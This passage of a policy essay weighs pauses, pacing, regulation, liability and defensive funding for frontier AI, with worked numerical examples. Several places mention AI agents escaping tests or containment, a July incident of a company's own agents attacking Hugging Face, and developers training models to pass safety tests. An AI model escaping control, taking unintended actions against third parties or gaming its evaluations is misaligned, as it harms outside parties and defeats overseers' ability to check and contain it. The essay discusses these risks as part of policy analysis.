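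Neither threshold shows whether to wait another year, since a risk may be worth taking eventually but still be worth reducing first. A rough calculation in Bostrom's own terms is more useful. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose superintelligence would save everyone who lived to see it, but has a 20% chance of killing everyone. A one-year delay then benefits people now alive if it lowers the risk from 20% to below about 19.4%. The calculation ignores any preference for having benefits sooner, but it suggests that a delay doesn't have to reduce the risk much to be worthwhile.

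Bostrom also finds that the best strategy is often to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a version of the late freeze discussed earlier and has the same weakness.

Much of the loss from a delay is avoidable if people can keep using existing models. In a hypothetical example, existing models provide 100 units of benefit a year, and a year of normal progress would add 50.

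| Policy over two years | First year | Second year | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 100 | 150 | 250 | None |
| Progress at half speed, deployment free | 100 | 125 | 225 | 25 |
| No progress, deployment free | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Computing power cut by 95% | 5 | 5 | 10 | 240 |

The last row assumes that benefits fall in proportion to computing power. That is probably too pessimistic, because people would save the remaining chips for the most valuable uses. Pacing could also turn out better than the table shows, since a cap on research leaves more chips for customers. A hospital that barely uses AI today might gain more from help using current models than it would lose by waiting for the next one.

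### Debts that still have to be paid

Companies that borrow to build data centres expect to repay the loans with earnings from future models. Suppose a company has borrowed $60 billion for chips at 7% interest and has to repay it over five years, at about $14.6 billion a year. Its current models earn $12 billion a year after other costs, and it expects the next one to raise this to $20 billion. If a halt prevents the next model, the company is $2.6 billion short every year. It must then find new investors, renegotiate its loans or sell chips.

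A research cap is easier for this company to survive. It could move chips from research to serving customers, and if its earnings rose by a quarter, to $15 billion, it could barely pay its debts. But this works only if customers want that much more of today's AI. If every company offers extra capacity at the same time, prices will fall.

*We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of pacing, expresses concern that the two leading companies are driven by competition and by the need to pay off debts and justify their valuations. On this view, debt makes a voluntary slowdown less likely, because the companies that most need to slow down can least afford to. Debt also gives their lenders a reason to lobby against a compulsory slowdown.

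Some opponents of a pause expect it to slow AI progress long after it ends. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on heavy investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter". Afterwards, AI would advance only as fast as chips got cheaper. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than taking even a moderate existential risk.

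Critics of a pause often warn of both an AI winter and a large overhang, but the two can't both happen in full. If investors stop paying for chips, the supply won't double every year. If they keep paying because they expect the pause to end, the industry survives but the overhang grows. The middle case may be the most awkward, because failed companies would sell their chips cheaply to buyers who are harder for regulators to monitor.

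Mild pacing hasn't frightened investors so far. Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning it announced its 14-day waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so other factors were clearly affecting the price too. The reaction to such small delays is also weak evidence of what a two-year halt would do.

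Limits on data centre construction hurt other people. *The Data Center Pause We Need* (Bernstein and Bloom, 2026), by two former Obama administration officials, reports that over two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres in their communities, while unions warn that local bans endanger thousands of building jobs. Bernstein and Bloom support a pause and would use it to negotiate lasting agreements between builders, investors, unions and host communities. A construction pause would also reduce the overhang of chips. But it would stop buildings that serve hospitals as well as those that train frontier models, so it would give up more of AI's benefits than a research cap does.

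### Earlier moratoria

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Biologists seem to have complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched its risk. Biologists then bred bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the research it funded.

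The rules pushed some work abroad. In 1978, Harvard scientists who wanted to produce human insulin in bacteria took their experiment to a British military laboratory that had the secure facilities they needed. The start-up Genentech built the insulin gene from chemicals, a method the rules restricted less, and succeeded first. Insulin made in bacteria reached patients in 1982, so the moratorium didn't destroy the field.

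Asilomar went well partly because the moratorium lasted only seven months and ended with a condition scientists knew how to meet. Microbiologists already had sealed cabinets, filters and decades of experience with dangerous germs. AI developers have nothing as reliable for containing a system that might try to escape.

The US pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer and settled less. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding new experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted about ten of them. The pause didn't bind private or foreign funders, and officials had to decide which experiments it covered. In 2016 they concluded that it didn't cover a bat coronavirus project carried out partly in Wuhan, and people have argued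 bitterly about that decision since Covid.

During the pause, consultants wrote a very long assessment of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board made recommendations. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of proposed experiments. The review didn't settle the argument over the research, and in May 2025 President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

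The best precedent for an overhang comes from nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. France, which hadn't joined the pause, tested its first bomb in 1960. Soviet designers kept working, and when their government resumed testing in September 1961, it exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. But the United States had used the time to begin a research programme on detecting tests from a distance. In 1963 the three countries agreed to ban all tests except those underground.

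These cases suggest that a moratorium can end without a catastrophe or a permanent ban. But none involved a technology that helped build its own successor, and none delayed an industry with as much debt as AI's.

### Leicht's objection to stopping and restarting

In an earlier essay, "Press Play To Continue", Leicht argued that a pause would be a blunder. He thought AI was developing under fairly good conditions, with little unused compute, several competing developers and a supply chain controlled by liberal democracies. A pause would give up these advantages, with no guarantee that they would exist when development resumed. It would also probably fall short of what safety advocates want. If America paused alone, without export controls or limits on the models companies use internally, it could lose its lead over China without restricting the riskiest work.

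*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that people would pause in order to improve the situation, so it makes no sense to assume the odds of a good outcome would stay the same. It adds that Leicht's list of good conditions omits that nobody has solved alignment. One commenter points out that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a data centre moratorium already restricts chip exports to countries without similar protections, so even the political version of a pause isn't quite as crude as Leicht feared.

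In his reply, Leicht accepts that he hadn't fully developed the lottery comparison, but he gives a better argument for it. He argues that a pause would badly damage the companies and investors behind today's AI, while everyone would still know that advanced AI was possible. Other groups would look for new methods, perhaps ones designed to avoid detection, and might not need such a visible supply chain. This is a serious objection to a pause of many years, but a much weaker one to a halt of a few months, which would probably leave the same companies, factories and methods in place.

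Leicht expects governments to slow AI down anyway, once more incidents frighten them. If nobody has prepared a careful method, he thinks they will shut down a company or two, ban new models or simply forbid recursive self-improvement. He would therefore prepare three types of pacing and use them in sequence:

- **Input limits** reduce the resources that go into AI progress, as a research compute cap does. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that his company might move compute from research to running its products. Leicht likes how easy these limits are to measure, but thinks companies could get around them fairly easily.
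- **Safety gates** require a developer to meet a standard before it continues, as safety-case-based pacing does.
- **Speed limits** allow only a certain amount of progress at a time. Amodei's waiting period is an attempt at one.

Each type of delay ends differently. A legislature can raise an input limit gradually, which helps avoid a jump. A safety gate opens automatically when a developer meets the standard, but stays closed if nobody can. A speed limit may never have to end, because a regulator can raise it as institutions learn to handle faster progress. This is an advantage of pacing over a pause, since nobody has to choose a single moment to restart.

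### What should end a pause

Anyone who designs a pause has to choose what will end it, and companies and governments will try to influence whatever they choose.

| What ends the pause | How people could game it | How it could become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Companies stockpile chips and ideas, then wait | Legislators extend it every time |
| A safety condition | Developers train models to pass the test, or put pressure on auditors | Nobody can meet the standard |
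| A defence milestone | Agencies count easy repairs or stop looking for problems | New problems arrive faster than defenders fix old ones |
| A rival's progress | Companies exaggerate the rival's progress, or the rival bluffs | The rival stops too, so nothing triggers a restart |

A fixed end date is the easiest to understand, and it lets companies plan their borrowing. But it ends the pause whether or not anyone has made progress on safety, and companies can prepare for that date, as the Soviet Union did.

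A safety condition addresses the reason for the pause, but how hard it is to meet depends on how sure people want to be. Researchers may be able to show that a model is probably safe long before they can show that the chance of disaster is below 1%. Lifland expects that a slowdown would need to last many years, partly because he wants people to be highly confident before they go ahead. An international condition would be even harder to meet. Carlsmith expects that the institutions approving each new step would struggle to judge safety unless rival countries shared algorithms and other secrets.

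Tying the end of a pause to a defence milestone gives people a reason to finish the defensive work, but a badly chosen milestone may be impossible to reach. If a pause lasted until maintainers had patched every open-source flaw that Anthropic had reported, it might never end, because new reports have been arriving much faster than patches. A milestone should depend on what defenders can control, such as the share of hospitals that install a critical patch within a week. Inspectors would need to check a random sample of hospitals, because officials who want the pause to end could otherwise report success too early.

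A rival's progress is the hardest thing to measure from outside. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union had more missiles, but the "missile gap" turned out to favour America. A company that wants to resume development could deliberately exaggerate China's progress, and a single impressive Chinese test score might be enough to make the claim convincing. Lifland's test for resuming is whether China seems determined to race, which also requires officials to judge China's intentions.

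#### Whether politicians would ever restart

In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra doubts that any of these conditions would matter much, because politics would make restarting virtually impossible. Developers who foresaw this would have a strong reason to cheat, and antra doubts that anyone could prevent secret training for more than three or four years. A commenter on the piece expects people to want to resume once they have good reason to trust AI. Asilomar and the gain-of-function pause support this view, but in both cases scientists who wanted to resume had great influence over the decision. A pause that began because voters disliked AI might be harder to end.

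The voting rule for ending a pause could matter as much as the condition for ending it. Suppose five governments review a pause every year, and each independently has an 80% chance of judging correctly whether it is safe to restart. If all five must agree to restart, they have only a 33% chance of agreeing in any year when it is safe (0.8^5), so a safe restart takes three reviews on average. If the pause instead ends unless all five vote to renew it, there is a 67% chance that it ends at the first review even if the danger remains. With a majority vote, the chance of either mistake is only about 6% at each review. Requiring unanimity to restart suits people who fear extinction most, while requiring it to renew the pause suits those who mainly fear a permanent halt.

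#### Pausing only when a test shows danger

A conditional pause starts only when a model shows a specified dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers without help. It ends when the developer shows it has dealt with the danger. Like the late freeze, it would give researchers a more capable model to study. Supporters add that the evidence that triggered the pause would make people more willing to continue it. Companies may accept it more readily, since they give up nothing today.

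Like other late measures, a pause triggered by a test score relies on a test that may miss the danger. A lower threshold leaves more room for error. If evaluators think a model becomes dangerous when it completes 40 of 50 test tasks, the pause could begin at 10. But a low threshold also makes the policy more like an immediate pause and gives researchers a weaker model to study. Threshold rules are also harder to explain to the public and contain more details for companies to dispute.

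*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that people who say "maybe pause later" never explain what they would do if they became convinced that only a global pause could make AI safe enough. A conditional pause answers this objection only if the law names the test, the evaluators and the official who must stop the training, and does so before anyone knows which company will fail. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Without a published test, outsiders can't tell what evidence would convince the company of that.

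The legislation could also set a date for the pause to end unless a majority of independent reviewers finds that the danger remains, and require developers to resume in small steps. This would leave room for the mistake of ending the pause too early or too late. But the reviewers would need enough authority to extend the pause while companies were losing billions of dollars, and enough independence to end it while the public was still afraid.

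## How the strategy compares with ordinary regulation of frontier models

No American law yet imposes a slowdown, so none gives reviewers authority over one. Existing laws on frontier AI mostly cover how companies test models, release them and report accidents. Some people think stronger laws of this kind would be enough. Others would rely on lawsuits, or on making society harder to damage.

### What the laws require now

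California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
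- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Companies largely choose their own safety standards, but the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those standards. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people unprotected. California therefore began by collecting evidence for later laws. The report adds that the state will still have to respond to recursive self-improvement.

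New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version leaves this out. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time as the RAISE Act, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

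The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, follow copyright law and summarise their training data. If training takes more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also ask a company to withdraw a model from the European market and fine it for refusing, but the company could still use the model for research in California.

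None of these laws limits how much compute a company uses for research or how soon it may use a new model to build the next one. Testing can delay releases without slowing progress. Suppose a regulator takes 30 days to review every model before its release, while the company's own researchers keep using it. Every release then comes 30 days late, but the time between releases stays the same. The delays add up only if the review also delays research.

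SB 53 does include a small step towards distributed AI. It provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature pays for it.

### What the White House and Congress have proposed

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an executive order from June that invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of protection at companies: controls on training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that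 hears from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success, while Amodei called it only "a start". The White House has since applied some pressure by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

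Hashim and colleagues also compare the three main bills in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act asks the least of companies, with no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalise the administration's current practice.
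- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, inside or outside the company.

Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses speed. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into improving them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

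The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, a general speed limit could not begin until July 2028. Lifland and his co-authors expect AI to fully automate AI research during 2027. If they are right, the government could stop a particular dangerous model in time, but a general speed limit would come too late.

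Senator Bernie Sanders wants a stricter measure, a ban on superintelligence, but it has made little progress. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that senators did not expect Sanders's proposal or two other AI safety bills to advance.

#### Whether federal law should override the states

Earlier federal proposals would have stopped states from making their own AI rules. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described one of them, the Great American AI Act, as the best federal framework yet proposed, but said it would do more harm than good unless Congress removed the ban on state rules. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. This matters for a slowdown because a federal law that did so could override California's SB 27, whose research cap and waiting period are the most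 concrete limit on the pace of AI development now before any American legislature.

#### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The first three are ordinary regulation, and the other two would slow development. He had argued in June that AI needed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which keeps unsafe aircraft on the ground. Until then he had supported transparency laws because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and early rules might have created paperwork without preventing harm. Mythos Preview's hacking ability helped convince him that the dangers were clear enough for binding rules.

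Politico published a leaked version of Anthropic's own draft bill in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's principles came a month later and go further, but legislators would learn more about the company's position from the bills it lobbies for.

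| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would it slow development? | Main help for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | In force in California; January 2027 in New York and Illinois | No | Incident reports |
| EU AI Act | In force | No, though the Commission can act against a model's release | Duty to protect models from theft |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | Companies agree to prevent unintended hacking |
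| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Only by blocking dangerous models | Independent tests |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Delays release until approval | Independent tests before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Yes | Government tests before release or internal use |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Yes | Tests and embedded evaluators |

These measures mainly give defenders information. A maintainer who learns of an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days has more time to respond, but still needs someone to write the patch.

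### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has started hosting the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

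An outside tester who sees only a finished model can't tell how the company uses it. An embedded evaluator might notice that researchers are already using a model that hasn't passed its safety review, or that a job labelled as safety work is really capabilities research. This is much of the information an inspector would need to enforce a cap or a waiting period.

Some redactions are reasonable, since a detailed account of how agents escaped from a test could help an attacker, and a description of a new training method could help a rival catch up. But a company could also redact a finding because it is embarrassing. One remedy would be to mark every redaction in the public report and give a regulator the full text. Delays may matter more than missing details. If a company releases a new model every two months and delays a report for 60 days, the public may learn about a danger only after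 the next model arrives.

Companies can also end voluntary arrangements. In September a coalition warned senators, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The signers, who included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wanted mandatory audits and safety standards set by the government. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would work for the government, and a company couldn't dismiss them.

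Even evaluators with full access may not have a good test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes the same point in arguing for licensing private verifiers, the approach in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills. Most of the best independent work comes from a few small groups, and licences could attract money and talent to the field. But companies might choose the most lenient verifier, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could prevent this by assigning verifiers itself.

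### Making developers pay for damage

Liability rules make whoever causes harm pay for it, so they can make companies more careful without legislators deciding which precautions to require. In January 2025, Buterin suggested that governments try liability before anything like his soft pause, and he considered applying it to users, suppliers and developers of AI. He was also interested in a more unusual rule that would make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacked it to cause a catastrophe. This would give hospitals and cloud companies a reason to improve their security, but it could also bankrupt a small clinic for failing to stop an attack that defeated much richer organisations.

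The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which seems to fit the July attack on Hugging Face. Another House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but both think liability can't ensure safety by itself.

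An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and a $10 billion precaution would reduce its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would prevent $50 billion of damage on average, so it is worth taking. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The precaution would save a company of that size at most $7 billion on average (0.5% of $1.4 trillion), which is less than it costs, so a company that cared only about money would skip it.

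Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, because insurers would charge careless companies more. But no insurer could cover $10 trillion in damages, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Liability works best for serious harms that a company or its insurer could pay for, such as an agent breaking into another company's servers.

Liability for accidents could make AI less distributed. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them after the first accident, so it might face claims for as long as anyone uses the model. A large company could insure itself or keep its model closed, but a university might stop publishing weights.

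### Relying on resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for concentrating on resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society more like electricity did than like a new species would. Inventors may improve a technology quickly, but businesses take much longer to reorganise their work around it. For example, factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI spreads through the economy at a similar speed, people will have time to adapt.

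Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making models refuse harmful requests, because a user's intent is often unclear from the request. The same email might be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud. An email provider that sees thousands of copies going to strangers can more easily tell the difference, so they would strengthen the defences nearer to the victim.

They object to restricting access mainly because it could make society less resilient. Like Toner, they expect governments to find it increasingly hard to keep a capability scarce. If governments succeed, everyone depends on a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model can affect all its customers at once. Defenders also have fewer models to choose from, which was Hugging Face's problem in July.

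They support some regulation, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because these measures would be useful whether AI turned out to be ordinary or extremely dangerous. They would therefore have little reason to reject most of SB 53, though they would have plenty to reject a research cap.

The argument from slow adoption has two weaknesses. Attackers don't have to retrain staff or get a purchase approved, so they may adopt a new model long before a hospital does. Verizon found organisations taking longer to install patches at a time when attackers were getting faster. A company that automates its own research also doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. By May 2026, Anthropic's engineers were using Claude to write most of their code. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that most offices will change slowly, but society could still have less time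 than they expect.

### Four packages compared

For a comparison, it helps to separate four packages:

- **Regulation alone** means public reports, audits and the power to block a dangerous release, with no limit on research.
- **Slowing alone** means a research cap and a waiting period for the leading companies.
- **Defence and distribution alone** means public money for security, health and open models, with no new restrictions on developers.
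- **The combination** adds limits on the frontier to funded defences, and supports open models that lack dangerous abilities.

| Criterion | Regulation alone | Slowing alone | Defence and distribution alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks it addresses best | Careless releases and hidden accidents | AI advancing faster than people can control it | Misuse, and dependence on a few companies | All of these, if open-weight developers slow down too |
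| Time to take effect | Already in force for reports; 18 months after passage for most of the SAFE AI Act | Almost immediate for a simple pause; April 2027 at the earliest for SB 27 | Weeks for some software, years for clean air | Limits in months, some defences in years |
| Information needed | Reliable tests for danger | Records of how companies use chips and models | Where society is vulnerable | All three |
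| Ease of evasion | Fairly easy: keep the model internal or train it below the threshold | Fairly easy without audits: relabel research, outsource it or use small models | Little to evade, but organisations may not install the defences | As for slowing |
| Effect on concentration of power | Small if the rules exempt small developers; licences favour large ones | Depends on which developers it covers | Reduces it | Depends on who approves large training runs |
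| Political support | Broad public support; several bills in Congress | Most adults think AI is moving too fast, but the White House opposes slowing it | Few obvious opponents, but somebody has to pay | Possible support from both camps, but no major bill includes everything |

Regulation alone is the easiest package to start with, since much of it is already law, and it makes the others easier. To cap research, officials need records of how companies use compute, and to fund defences, they need to know which incidents are becoming common. But regulation alone does little about a model that a company never releases. A company could follow all three state laws while its models automated more and more of its research.

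Slowing frontier AI alone deals with that problem directly, but it gives nobody a reason to use the time well. Building defences and distributed alternatives alone can start with the least information about AI companies, since a ministry can buy air filters without inspecting a training run. But without a slowdown, this approach relies on defences keeping up with whatever the companies build.

The combination can cover more risks than the other packages, but it needs the most information and cooperation. Some of its supporters also disagree about publishing weights. Those who support open models may accept a cap on the largest companies but oppose any limit on publication, while those who fear superintelligence may want that limit.

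#### What the public wants

American voters are more worried about the speed of AI development than their politicians' choices would suggest. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Those who thought it was too fast included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample but would be larger for one party, so the Republican majority is uncertain.

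*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press's report on the same poll, adds that about eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This suggests that the strategic argument that China might overtake America persuades fewer voters than officials assume, though it doesn't answer the argument itself.

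The poll is better evidence of public support for regulation than of support for any particular slowdown. A person can think AI is moving too fast because they fear losing their job, and a research cap might not protect that job if it led companies to use more compute to sell current models. People also tend to support a policy less once they hear its drawbacks. Respondents also showed little trust in whoever would run the policy, with 67% disapproving of Trump's handling of AI and 39% thinking neither party could do a good job.

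### One model with dangerous hacking ability

Suppose a leading company is about to develop a model that can write working exploits for 5,000 flaws in widely used software. The numbers are invented, but the dates come from the earlier comparison of frontier and open-weight developers. As before, a slowdown halves the frontier's speed, and copying accounts for half of the followers' progress unless the government stops the copying from the start.

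Defenders start by patching 50 flaws a month with weaker models, then patch 100 a month once they have the new model. If a government pays for more maintainers, these rates rise to 250 and 500. In every case, the company gives defenders the new model immediately and keeps it from the public, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

| Package | Company finishes the model | Flaws patched by then | Open version appears | Flaws patched by then |
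|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation alone | Month 6 | 300 | Month 12 | 900 |
| Slowing alone | Month 12 | 600 | Month 14 | 800 |
| Defence and distribution alone | Month 6 | 1,500 | Month 12 | 4,500 |
| Combination, with copying | Month 12 | 3,000 | Month 14 | 4,000 |
| Combination, without copying | Month 12 | 3,000 | Month 24 | All 5,000 |

Under regulation alone, the company tests the model and reports its hacking ability. A federal regulator with the powers in the MONITOR or SAFE AI bills could block a general release, a power California's current law doesn't provide. But nobody pays for extra repairs, so 4,100 flaws remain when the open version appears. If its developer is in another country, an American regulator may be unable to control when that happens.

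Slowing alone gives defenders two more months before the open version appears, but they patch 100 fewer flaws because they spend most of the time with weaker tools and have the new model for only two months instead of six.

Funding maintainers makes the largest difference in this example. Defence alone leaves just 500 flaws, but only if the company is willing to hold the model back. If it released the model in month 6 and attackers got around its safeguards, 3,500 flaws would still be unpatched. Public support for open models could cause a similar problem. If that support halved the followers' lag to three months, the open version would appear in month 9, with 2,000 flaws unpatched. Adding regulation to the funding would stop the American company from releasing the model early, but it might not delay a foreign open version.

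Combining a slowdown with defence does better than defence alone only if followers slow down too. If they keep copying, the combination leaves 1,000 flaws unpatched when the open version appears, compared with 500 under defence alone. Without copying, maintainers finish all 5,000 patches in month 16, eight months before attackers can download the model.

The ranking changes if the main danger is the company's own agents, as it was in July. They could escape as soon as the company finishes the model, so the number of flaws patched by that date matters most. By then the combination has patched 3,000, twice as many as defence alone and ten times as many as regulation alone. A planner who mainly fears criminals should therefore prioritise maintainers' salaries and early access for defenders, and add a slowdown only if it also covers the followers. If the agents are the main fear, the planner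 has a much stronger reason to slow the frontier, even if the followers don't slow down.

Organisations also have to install the patches, which took a median of 43 days in Verizon's study. Under defence alone, about 700 of the 4,500 patches would be less than 43 days old when the open version appeared, so a typical organisation wouldn't have installed them yet. The eight spare months in the best case would probably help hospitals and utilities most, because they can't easily switch off their systems for an update.
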